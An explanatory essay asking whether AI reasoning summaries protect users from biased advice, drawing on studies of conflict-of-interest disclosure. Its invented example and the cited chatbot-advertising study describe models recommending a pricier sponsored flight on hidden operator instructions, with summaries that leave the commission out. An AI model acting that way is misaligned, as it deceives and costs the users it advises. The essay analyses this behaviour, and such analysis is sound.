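# Visible AI Reasoning Summaries as Disclosure: Do They Protect Users or Hide Bias?

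## What is a reasoning summary, and what would it take for one to protect the reader?

A reasoning summary is a short text that an AI chatbot displays beside an answer, as an account of how the underlying model arrived at it. It condenses the reasoning trace, a longer text that the model generates before answering and that the user usually does not see. Companies present these summaries as a form of transparency. *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide for developers, describes them as offering insight into the model's internal reasoning. If so, a summary is a kind of disclosure, giving people some information about what influenced the advice they receive so that they can decide how far to rely on it. Medicine and finance have long used disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest, which arise when an adviser gains from advice that is not best for the person advised. Whether a reasoning summary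 can serve a similar purpose depends on what the model generates, how much of that the summary keeps, and what readers do with it.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A reasoning model generates a stretch of tokens before its answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The extra text improves results on mathematics, programming and other work where a first attempt often goes wrong.

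Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain why with an analogy. Picture a person alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and between resets there is time to read the board and add one word. Anything worth keeping has to go on the board. But much of the working happens in the person's head between one word and the next, and it need not leave a mark. A model is in a similar position. If S₀ is the input and M is the model, each cycle applies M to all the text so far and adds the resulting token to the end:

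Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Only the text passes from one cycle to the next, so a change in the trace changes everything the model computes afterwards. The trace therefore matters a great deal to the answer, but that doesn't mean it explains the answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs the first five numbers to compute the sixth, but nobody would call those five numbers an explanation of how it got 42, because they are the results of steps and don't include the rule behind them.

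A reasoning summary is further removed from the model's computation than the raw trace is. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the raw trace and provide a summary instead, and Anthropic uses a second model to write it. OpenAI prints a sample summary for a question asking for the capital of France. It describes the question as straightforward, includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, and ends with a decision to give a short answer. It reads like a person thinking aloud, which is probably part of its appeal.

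### A dearer flight

An answer is biased when something that should not influence it does, such as a sponsor or an opinion the user happened to state. For example, a traveller asks an assistant for a flight from Manchester to Lisbon. Two non-stop flights fit the request, one for £120 and another that is 20 minutes shorter but costs £230. The company that operates the assistant earns a commission on the £230 flight, and in the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, it has asked the model to favour that airline. The assistant recommends the £230 flight, but would have recommended the cheaper one without the commission.

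The flight example is invented, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. When they gave 23 models a similar choice, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. Assistants don't normally carry advertising this way today. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveys the platforms' official documents and finds a cautious approach, with advertisements clearly labelled and mostly separate from the answer. In the flight example, the commercial influence is unlabelled and inside the answer itself.

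Such an influence could leave no written sign because the operator's line is part of the input, S₀. Every cycle receives it, from the first token of the trace to the last token of the answer, and no cycle has to write it down. The trace may mention the commission, but it may equally well cover fares, times and baggage allowances and end with the more expensive flight without mentioning it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or summary reports what actually produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for it: the steps must be relevant to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. Under these requirements, a trace need not record every internal computation, but it must include a commission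 that decided the choice. A trace that omits the commission but compares the two fares and the two durations correctly could be sound and still be incomplete, and a traveller who checked the comparison line by line would find nothing wrong.

### Disclosing an interest and disclosing a process

The operator could disclose an interest by printing "This airline pays us a commission" above the recommendation. A panel with the text "I compared price and duration" discloses a process. Either disclosure can be present and true without the other.

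Consumer law already treats the main criteria for ranking offers and payment for a higher position as separate matters. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority lists each as a required disclosure under a 2019 EU directive. The directive's *Amendments to Directive 2005/29/EC* prohibit search results that do not clearly disclose such payment. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays* requires an airline information system that favours flights because of who operates them to disclose this at the top of each set of results. The Code's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) includes internet flight search tools among these systems.

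A notice about the commission tells the traveller about the adviser in general. It would appear whether or not the commission changed the recommendation, so it gives the traveller a reason for suspicion but no way to judge how much is due. An account of the process concerns this particular answer and gives the traveller something to check, but only for the considerations it includes.

A reasoning summary is a shortened account of a model's reasoning process. When a travel recommendation involves a commission, it discloses that interest only if the commission appeared in the reasoning trace and the summary kept it. Otherwise, the traveller learns only about fares and durations.

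### What the traveller might do

Suppose the panel beside the recommendation does mention the commission. The traveller may discount the advice, which means adjusting for the bias, for example by looking up the cheaper fare or giving the recommendation less weight. The traveller may instead trust the answer more, because showing the comparison seems careful and perhaps because showing the commission seems honest. Or the disclosure may make no difference, because the traveller doesn't open the panel, or reads it and books as before.

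*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which some of an AI's answers came with links to sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, but several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Links differ from reasoning summaries, but an unread summary could plausibly have the same effect.

If the panel omits the commission, it gives the traveller no reason to discount the recommendation, yet it can still raise their trust in it. A rationale launders a biased answer when it leaves out the bias and so makes the answer look impartial. "I compared price and duration, and this flight is 20 minutes shorter" launders the £230 flight, although every word of it is true. This can happen without anyone intending it. The operator wrote one line of instructions, the model generated some plausible considerations,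 and a second model condensed them accurately.

An explanation that satisfies people also makes them less likely to ask questions. In the same experiment, participants could write a follow-up question after each answer. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% did so if it came without an explanation, compared with 27.6% if it came with one. A recommendation without an explanation might at least have left the traveller wondering why, and asking about the cheaper flight may be the traveller's best defence.

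### Why more trust is no sign of protection

A summary panel may well increase users' trust in the assistant, which would be as consistent with harm as with benefit, even though the company testing it may count the increase as a success. Levy and colleagues warn that apparent rationality can increase trust without justifying it, and ratings from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* support this. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each answer justified itself. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for correct answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones.

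A better standard is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, a term that here also covers accepting a biased answer. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. To learn which of these displaying a reasoning summary affects, researchers have to measure how often readers accept good answers and bad answers separately.

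Two experiments make that count possible. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half of the time. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each question correctly. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each.

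| Experiment | What the display added | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | An explanation | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate verdicts and explanations | 67.8% → 77.4% | 56.2% → 64.6% |

Both columns rise because people agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The increase for wrong advice about cars is the least certain of these figures, because the differences in acceptance of wrong advice across all four versions of that display could be due to chance. When Mishra and colleagues pooled the versions, however, showing separate verdicts made people override wrong advice less often (35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%). Explanations alone made no clear difference. Neither experiment used reasoning summaries, so the table shows the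 effects a display can have, but it is not an estimate of a summary panel's effects.

The car buyers still made better decisions on average. With the fullest display, 66.9% of their judgements were correct, against 61.8% with the bare verdict, because the AI was right three times in four and they agreed with it more often. At the acceptance rates in the table, extra agreement would improve accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 47% of the time. This helps people who judge car prices with an impartial adviser, but it does little for the traveller, whose problem is the recommendations that an airline pays for. A display could improve decisions on average while making the sponsored recommendations cost the traveller more.

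### The condition for protection

Whether a summary protects the reader of a biased answer depends on a contest between how much of the bias the reader removes and how much more the reader relies on the answer. Five quantities describe it:

- f is the share of biases that the trace mentions.
- s is the share of those that the summary keeps.
- n is the share of those that the reader notices.
- d is the fraction of a noticed bias that the reader removes by discounting.
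- t is the proportional rise in reliance that the display causes.

Without a display, let the reader's reliance on biased answers count as 1 and the bias in them also count as 1, so that the harm is 1 × 1. The display raises reliance to 1 + t. It also gives the reader a chance to remove some of the bias. A bias has to get through the trace, the summary and the reader's attention before anyone can discount it, and the share that gets through is f·s·n. Readers take away a fraction d of each one. On average they remove f·s·n·d of the bias, and 1 − f·s·n·d remains. Harm with the display is the product of the new reliance and the remaining bias, and the display protects only if this is less than the harm without it:

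(1 + t)(1 − f·s·n·d) < 1

Some invented figures show how demanding this is. Let f = 0.5, s = 0.6, n = 0.5, d = 0.6 and t = 0.1. Out of 100 recommendations that the commission has biased, 50 traces mention the commission, 30 summaries keep it and 15 travellers notice it. Each of the 15 removes 60% of the bias, which together is equivalent to removing all the bias from nine recommendations. The remaining bias is 0.91 of what it was and reliance is 1.1 times what it was, so their product is 1.1 × 0.91 = 1.001. The 10% rise in reliance has cancelled the whole benefit, leaving the travellers very slightly worse off than with no panel.

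The four shares multiply, so their product is small even though none of them looks very low on its own. About half of the traces mention the bias, more than half of the summaries keep it, and readers who notice it correct for most of it. The condition can be rewritten as f·s·n·d > t/(1 + t), which gives the largest rise in reliance that a display can offset. If the summaries kept every mention of a bias and nothing else changed, the product would go from 0.09 to 0.15, and the display would protect readers as long as reliance rose by less than about 18%. It is much harder to make up for traces that rarely mention the bias. If only one trace in ten mentioned the commission, perfect summaries and perfect readers could offset a rise of at most 11%.

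Laundering is the case where f·s is zero and t is positive. Readers have nothing to discount, so harm rises by exactly t. If every reader ignores the display and its presence doesn't affect trust, n and t are zero and harm stays at 1.

The formula makes two assumptions that may be false. First, it multiplies the shares as though they were independent, so that a bias the trace mentions is no more or less likely than average to be one that readers notice and correct. In practice, the shares are probably correlated. A blunt sentence about a commission may stay in the summary, be noticed and prompt a strong correction, while a vague reference to "preferred partners" fails at every stage. Multiplying averages from separate experiments would then give the wrong result. Second, the formula assumes that readers would do no discounting without the display. Some travellers would have looked up the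 cheaper fare anyway, and if the panel persuades them not to, that harm has to be counted in t.

A further assumption is that t applies to every answer, biased or sound. The table allows a rough check of this. In the car experiment, acceptance rose by about 14% for correct advice and 15% for wrong advice, which is close to uniform. With the factual questions, it rose by about 16% for correct answers and only 6% for wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers do not measure t alone, because they include any discounting that took place. Proportional rises also shrink as acceptance approaches 100%. Still, a display that raised reliance mainly on sound answers would be much less dangerous than one that raised it on all answers.

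The formula covers only biased answers, so it leaves out how the display affects sound ones. Relying more on sound answers helps readers, but the display may instead lead them to discount those answers. A traveller who has learned about the commission may reject the sponsoring airline's flight even when it is the best one. Such mistakes could be common. In Mishra and colleagues' study, participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of all trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. A panel that made people suspicious of every recommendation would make t negative and easily meet the condition, but it would also drive many of them away from good flights.

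## What did laboratory experiments find when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest?

Experiments with human advisers suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can make the advice itself more biased. The condition for protection leaves out this effect because it treats the bias in the advice as fixed and covers only how much of it the reader removes.

Economic theory suggests the opposite. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, listeners rely less on advice the further the adviser's interests diverge from their own. People who learn of a conflict should therefore rely less on the advice, which should leave them better off and the adviser worse off. But this assumes that they know how much to discount it.

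### Coins in a jar

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the expectation with jars of coins. The full figures are in Cain's dissertation of the same title. The 147 Carnegie Mellon University students who took part each played either an adviser or an estimator for six rounds, with a different jar in each round. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers were told only that each jar held between $10 and $30. They examined it closely and wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator. Estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and wrote down their own estimates.

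An estimator who came within 50 cents of the true value earned $5, and the payment fell in steps to nothing for errors above $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate estimate, and estimators read this in a note on the form. The remaining advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. In one condition, estimators read about this arrangement in a note in large bold type under the suggestion, while in the other they were not told about it.

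Advisers also privately recorded their own best estimate and could earn a bonus if it was accurate. The gap between this estimate and their suggestion shows how far they exaggerated.

| Average per round | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
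| Suggestion minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, and their errors grew. With disclosure, estimators earned 21% less and advisers earned 24% more than without it. The increases in exaggeration and error are statistically significant. The differences in earnings narrowly miss the usual threshold (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers), and the rise in the average estimate could easily be due to chance.

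People's tendency to underestimate coins complicates the result. The jars held $18.16 on average, and inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimators were further off, some too high and others too low. An estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could move away from the correct answer. Cain therefore recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what advisers with a shared interest privately thought it was. Estimators then earned $2.42 with a shared interest, $1.89 with an undisclosed conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one, and the loss from disclosure was statistically significant.

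### House prices

A second experiment replaced the coins with houses, which people could value more accurately. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) published this line of work in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and the dissertation contains an earlier version with 261 participants. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Everyone had a photograph, a map and the basic details of each house. Advisers also had its tax valuation and the prices of comparable houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand, which made it hard to overlook.

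Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested prices $31,351 above their private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed and $51,562 above them when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice much more when they knew of the conflict. This time the difference was statistically significant, and discounting now moved them towards the right answer. They still earned over a third less per house with disclosure ($0.87) than without it ($1.37). Learning the true prices of earlier houses did not help them, but they had only two rounds of feedback.

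In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study by Cain and colleagues. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. She found little or no evidence that disclosure affected the estimators' judgements, such as by making their estimates higher or less accurate, but when she pooled her data with the original data, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure. The evidence is therefore stronger for the change in advisers' behaviour than for the effects on estimators.

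### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers give more extreme advice because they expect the listener to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to give biased advice because the listener now knows about the conflict. Either motive would lead an adviser to suggest a higher number, so we can't tell from the suggestions alone which motive the adviser had.

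Two studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* examined these motives. To test the moral motive, the researchers asked advisers to rate how ethical it was to deliberately give a figure outside a range that contained the true number of jelly beans in a jar. People tended to find misleading advice more acceptable when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* describes an experiment that found neither motive. The researchers measured how advisers expected listeners to react, which let them separate a strategic response from a moral one. Advisers did not expect disclosure to change listeners' behaviour much, so they had little reason to exaggerate in advance. They also did not consider deception more acceptable with disclosure. Both motives seem to depend on the situation rather than follow automatically from disclosure.

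### Why people discount too little

The averages from the coin and house experiments give a rough estimate of how much bias people removed. When advisers disclosed a conflict, their advice about the coins was $7.68 higher than advice from advisers with a shared interest, but estimates were only $3.93 higher, so estimators removed about 49% of the bias. The same calculation for the houses also gives 49%. This suggests that d, the fraction of a noticed bias that a reader removes, is about one half. Some of that discounting would have happened anyway, since estimators who didn't know about the conflict removed 29% of the bias in the coin experiment and 41% in the house experiment. If disclosure doubles the bias, a reader who used to trust the advice fully and now removes half the bias is left with as much bias as before.

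Cain gives several reasons why people don't discount conflicted advice enough. To discount it correctly, they have to work out how much the conflict has biased this particular adviser, which depends on how tempting the money is and how seriously the adviser takes professional duties. Much of the bias is unintentional, but most people think of a conflict of interest as a choice to deceive, so a client who decides that the adviser is honest may wrongly conclude that the advice is sound. People also more readily believe that doctors in general can be influenced than that their own doctor can.

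People may fail to disregard a number even when they know it is worthless. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of judgements to stay close to a number already in mind. In one study, people turned part of their telephone number into a date, then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses moved towards the date from their telephone number.

Cain and Moore tested whether a warning reduces the influence of a biased suggestion. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. One group read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, and another that it came from someone trying to push it down. A third group read that the number was random, and a fourth saw a vague notice that someone might have been trying to influence them. The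 suggested number strongly affected the answers. The choice of warning made no significant difference, even though some warnings indicated which way to adjust and accurate answers improved the students' chances of winning $100.

### Less trust, more compliance

People may also follow advice that they have already judged to be bad. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on this, with 1,170 participants. An adviser recommended one of two lotteries to another person, the chooser. Each lottery had six prizes that depended on the roll of a die. One lottery was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. In most of the experiments, an adviser with a conflict won a roll of the die only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Choosers could see the prizes for themselves, so they did not need the adviser's knowledge, and in the basic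 version they chose while the adviser watched.

In the first experiment, advisers in the disclosure group had to write that they would get a roll if the chooser took the worse lottery and nothing otherwise. Among people whose adviser recommended that lottery, 53% took it without disclosure and 81% took it with disclosure. Trust fell even though more people followed the advice. On a five-point scale, agreement that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86, while the wish to help the adviser rose from 3.03 to 3.44 and discomfort at turning down the advice rose from 2.57 to 3.14.

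Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a beggar's request. "I gain if you choose this" can sound like "please choose this", and refusing is awkward when both people know what the adviser will lose. Generosity is a poor explanation for following the advice, since choosers who received the disclosure were less pleased with their choice and, if anything, liked their adviser less.

The result held when the prizes were larger, including a $50 voucher, and when only the adviser knew what one of the prizes was. The effect was smaller, but still present, under private conditions.

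| Situation | Took the worse lottery on advice, no disclosure | Took it on advice, adviser disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Adviser knew more than the chooser | 64% | 87% |
| Choice in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| The same people, after reconsidering in private | 28% | 50% |
| Choice in private from the start | 15% | 59% |

Of the people who had followed a disclosed recommendation in front of the adviser, 43% changed their minds when given a chance to reconsider after the adviser had left. Nobody in the group without disclosure did. Yet people who chose in private from the start were still far more likely to take the worse lottery if they had received a disclosure. They had already met the adviser, who would learn the result some days later from whether a voucher arrived.

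Choosers were also more likely to follow bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict than when a note did. In the third experiment, all choosers learned about the conflict, either from the adviser or from a note in their own instructions. Of those advised to take the worse lottery, 84% took it when the adviser disclosed the conflict and 52% when the note did. Trust was about the same in both groups. A fourth experiment also varied whether the adviser knew about the note. The bad advice was followed by 92% of choosers when the adviser disclosed the conflict, 72% when a note disclosed it and the adviser knew about the note, and 47% when the adviser did not know.

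These two experiments are good evidence for having someone other than the adviser make the disclosure, but they do not show that such a disclosure protects anyone, because neither included a group without disclosure. The nearest comparison is with the first experiment, where 53% followed bad advice when the conflict was not disclosed. In the third, 52% did so after reading a note, although the worse lottery was less attractive than in the first.

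The advisers' own choices are also some evidence of moral licensing. An adviser whose chooser took the worse lottery could then privately pick either lottery for themselves. In the first experiment, 33% of those who had hidden the conflict picked the better lottery, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. Those who had hidden the conflict may have been trying to convince themselves that their advice was sound. The second experiment found a similar but smaller difference, which could be due to chance. Disclosure did not make advisers significantly more likely to recommend the worse lottery, but more than three quarters already recommended it without disclosure, which left little room for an increase.

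*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments on a related pressure, three of them with imagined medical consultations. After a disclosure, people worried that turning down the advice would signal distrust of the adviser. A patient may find it easier to accept a doubtful treatment than to appear to accuse a doctor of recommending it for money.

### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

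Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always reduce trust. A client who hears that a financial adviser has invested in a fund may conclude that the adviser knows a lot about it, and a patient may see a doctor's links with a drug company as a sign of professional standing.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports a field study and five experiments with online blogs, where a disclosure can act as a sign of expertise. The disclosures were short, clear and conspicuous, as regulators often want, but readers saw them among everything else on the page. A reader who forms a quick impression may see someone well connected in their field, but might reach a different conclusion after stopping to ask how the connection affects the advice. In the coin and house experiments, the disclosure was directly beneath a single number and there was little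 else to read.

Disclosure can also do harm when the advice is good. In six experiments reported in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020), people received high-quality advice and enough information to recognize its quality. Those who also received a disclosure were still more inclined to change advisers. Disclosure can therefore make some people too suspicious, as well as making others too trusting.

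### Experiments in which disclosure reduced bias

Other researchers argue that the coin-jar experiments lacked things that restrain advisers in real life. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the harmful effect but found that it shrank or even reversed as participants gained experience and had reputations to protect. In a 2006 working paper, they suggest that the original result might have arisen because the participants were inexperienced, and so might matter less for auditors, who are professionals.

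*Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) paired 202 students as investors and advisers. Each investor had 100 points and could put any number of them into a risky asset. The stake doubled if the investor predicted a hidden number to within 10 and halved otherwise. The hidden number was 32, but advisers knew only that it lay between 26 and 50, so unbiased advice was the midpoint, 38. Advisers earned a bonus that grew with the investor's prediction, but only if the investor put something into the asset, so a suspicious investor could deny them the bonus by not investing. In some sessions, investors could also commit themselves to a penalty. If they then lost money, they would pay 10 points, and the adviser would lose 25 if the advice was more than 10 away from the hidden number.

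Without disclosure, advice was on average 20 points away from 38, whether or not penalties were available. With disclosure alone, the gap was 15 points, but the difference could be due to chance. With both disclosure and penalties, the gap fell to 10 points, and investors earned 134 points, compared with 93 to 112 in the other groups. The threat of a penalty seems to have been enough, because only 15% of investors in that group imposed one.

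With both disclosure and penalties, investors did better because the advice was better, not because they had become better at discounting it. They moved an average of only 3 points away from the advice, the smallest adjustment in any group. Some investors did use the disclosure to decide against investing. When no penalty was available, 22% of those who knew about the conflict put nothing into the asset, whereas all of those who did not know about it invested.

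The effect of disclosure on advisers may depend on professional norms. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure decreases bias where the norm is to put clients first and increases it where the norm is to look after oneself, because it reminds advisers of what their setting expects of them.

### The dispute over these results

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the favourable experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to see. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value to within a very narrow range, and many advisers gave figures outside it. Listeners often discovered the lie from feedback after each round, and a disclosure means much more from someone who has just been caught lying. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically fined advisers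 for sufficiently bad advice if the investor had chosen the penalty and lost money. Church and Kuang acknowledge that outside the laboratory it may be hard to tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck.

Cain and Banker make a similar point about Sah's work on norms. In some of her designs, the medical advisers knew that the option they recommended was worse, while the financial advisers could plausibly have believed in theirs. A difference between the two groups might then come from how easily each could deny giving bad advice, not from the norms of medicine. Where Sah corrected this, they argue, her results concern deliberate lying, whereas a doctor who has accepted a drug company's money may sincerely believe in the drug.

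Cain is defending his own earlier experiments, but readers can check the features he criticises. His objection also applies to some of the evidence that supports him, because the lottery experiments used an option that was clearly worse. But this makes their result more striking, since people could see that the advice was bad and still followed it more often after a disclosure.

The objection matters for chatbots because a biased recommendation usually has some real merit. The £230 flight is 20 minutes shorter, so a traveller who learns about the commission still can't tell whether the chatbot recommended it for the commission or for the time saved.

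Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tried to keep clients unsure whether bad advice was deliberate, while giving advisers a reason to care what people thought of them. In sessions with 72 participants in all, advisers estimated the value of two jars of coins from photographs. Each client chose an adviser, read that adviser's estimates, picked a jar and rated the adviser from one to five stars. Other clients could see these ratings in later rounds. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and another 50 cents if that client picked Jar A. The coins were hard enough to value that any single wrong estimate could have been an honest mistake.

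Without disclosure, advisers did not systematically favour Jar A, the jar that paid them a bonus. With disclosure, they valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was Jar A than when it was Jar B. Fear of a bad rating had kept their advice fair until clients learned about the bonus. Clients showed no sign of punishing biased estimates more after disclosure. For any given pair of estimates, they were about 12% less likely to choose Jar B with disclosure than without it, so they shifted towards the jar that paid the adviser.

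Koch and Schmidt likewise observed that hiding a conflict can help advisers build a reputation, although in their experiment reputation also made disclosure less harmful. Deck and Tracy point out two limits of their design. Most of an adviser's income came from being chosen, which made the conflict fairly small, and clients received some information about the jar they had turned down. If commissions were larger, or if clients never discovered the quality of their choice, concern for reputation might be too weak to restrain advisers, even without disclosure.

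None of the advisers in these experiments could turn the conflict down, which real advisers sometimes can.

### Which effects could occur with a machine?

These experiments involved people advising people, so applying them to chatbots takes some inference. Anchoring is the easiest effect to apply, because it occurs even with random numbers and no adviser. A traveller who reads about the commission may still start from the £230 flight and adjust too little. People can also misjudge the size of a bias without having a relationship with the adviser. The size may well be harder to judge with a chatbot, since most people have dealt with salespeople but have little idea how far one line of instructions can shift a model's answer. The expertise effect could also carry over. A reasoning summary, like a disclosure on a blog, is a piece of text among other text, and readers may take it as a sign of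 competence without thinking about what it means for the advice.

The pressure to comply depends much more on another person. A chatbot earns nothing from the booking, and the traveller can close the window without disappointing anyone. Deck and Tracy's clients dealt with advisers only through a computer and still leaned towards the adviser's jar, but they knew that a person would receive the bonus. A similar pressure might arise if users felt attached to an assistant, or if the panel made them think of a person whose income depended on the sale. The worry about insulting an adviser should be weaker still, unless people come to treat the chatbot as having feelings.

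Moral licensing, as these researchers describe it, requires an adviser with a conscience, and strategic exaggeration requires one with a stake in the reader's decision and an expectation about how the reader will respond. A model's advice could become more biased after disclosure even if the model has none of these, because the people running the company behind it can have them all. If they expected a commission notice to put travellers off, they could instruct the model to recommend the sponsored flight more strongly.

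## Do patients, doctors and investors make use of disclosures in practice?

Few people use a disclosure to correct for the bias it reveals. Patients who learn that industry pays their doctor mostly behave as they did before, and patients who hear a surgeon admit a bias may trust the surgeon more. Some doctors and borrowers do react against a disclosed conflict of interest, but they may then reject good evidence or a cheaper loan. Large investors are the best at discounting conflicted advice, probably because they know the direction and rough size of the bias.

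### Learning about a conflict and carrying on

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, tested disclosure on 1,903 patients who attended outpatient clinics at a large US academic hospital in 2015 and 2016. Their doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. The researchers randomly varied whether the patients' appointment reminder letters left out these payments, disclosed them, or disclosed them and explained the risks and benefits of doctors' relationships with industry.

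The letters disclosing doctors' financial relationships made no difference to how many patients missed or cancelled their appointments. Of the 1,276 patients eligible for a survey after their appointment, 867 completed it. Those who had received a disclosure knew more about their doctor's financial relationships, but their trust in the doctor and the hospital was not significantly different. Explaining the risks or benefits did not significantly change any of the results.

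These patients had learned something from the letter, so they had not simply overlooked it. In the condition for protection, more of them noticed the bias (n), but the share of it they removed (d) seems to have stayed close to zero. The evidence on d is indirect, because a patient can keep an appointment, trust the doctor and still question a prescription. Average trust could also have stayed the same because some patients trusted their doctor more and others less. Rose and colleagues conclude that the letters work as education, but that disclosure is no cure-all if patients are supposed to allow for a doctor's bias when they make decisions.

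It is hard to say what the patients should have done with the information. A yearly total doesn't show which prescription the money influenced, if it influenced any. The patients had also already chosen a doctor and booked an appointment by the time the letter arrived.

Disclosures can also have little effect on how doctors judge drug trials. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (2014), general practitioners judged trials from their abstracts, the short summaries at the start of medical papers. The study found no evidence that a statement about funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results* (2019) reports a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists and a fictitious antipsychotic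 drug. Disclosing industry funding was not associated with how reliable or relevant the psychiatrists thought the results were, but they were more critical of the abstract when it reported a positive outcome.

The researchers noticed a striking gap between the psychiatrists' attitudes towards the pharmaceutical industry and their judgements of the trial. Doctors' own predictions may be a poor guide to how they use disclosures. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a summary of earlier research, notes that most physicians say they would discount findings from a source with a conflict of interest.

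### Trusting the adviser more

A man with early prostate cancer can often choose between surgery, radiation and active surveillance, which means monitoring the disease and treating it only if it progresses. The options are about equally effective, so the best choice depends partly on how he feels about their drawbacks. Specialists tend to favour their own treatment. In one survey, 79% of male surgeons said they would have chosen surgery for themselves, and 92% of radiation oncologists said they would have chosen radiation. These doctors appear to believe in what they recommend, so a surgeon can disclose this bias without admitting to dishonesty.

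Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust and treatment choice*, analysed recorded conversations between 219 patients and their surgeons at four medical centres for US veterans. The University of Utah's *When doctors admit bias, patients are more likely to trust them* (2016) gives the main figures. In 35 of the conversations, the surgeon acknowledged a bias towards operating, and 25 of those patients (71%) chose surgery. Only 47 of the other 184 patients (about 25%) did so.

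Before their consultations, the two groups of patients did not differ significantly in how many preferred surgery. The difference in their choices remained after the researchers controlled for demographics, disease stage and how much patients wanted to share in the decision. But surgeons who disclosed the bias also recommended surgery more forcefully, so it is unclear from the recordings how much of the difference came from the disclosure.

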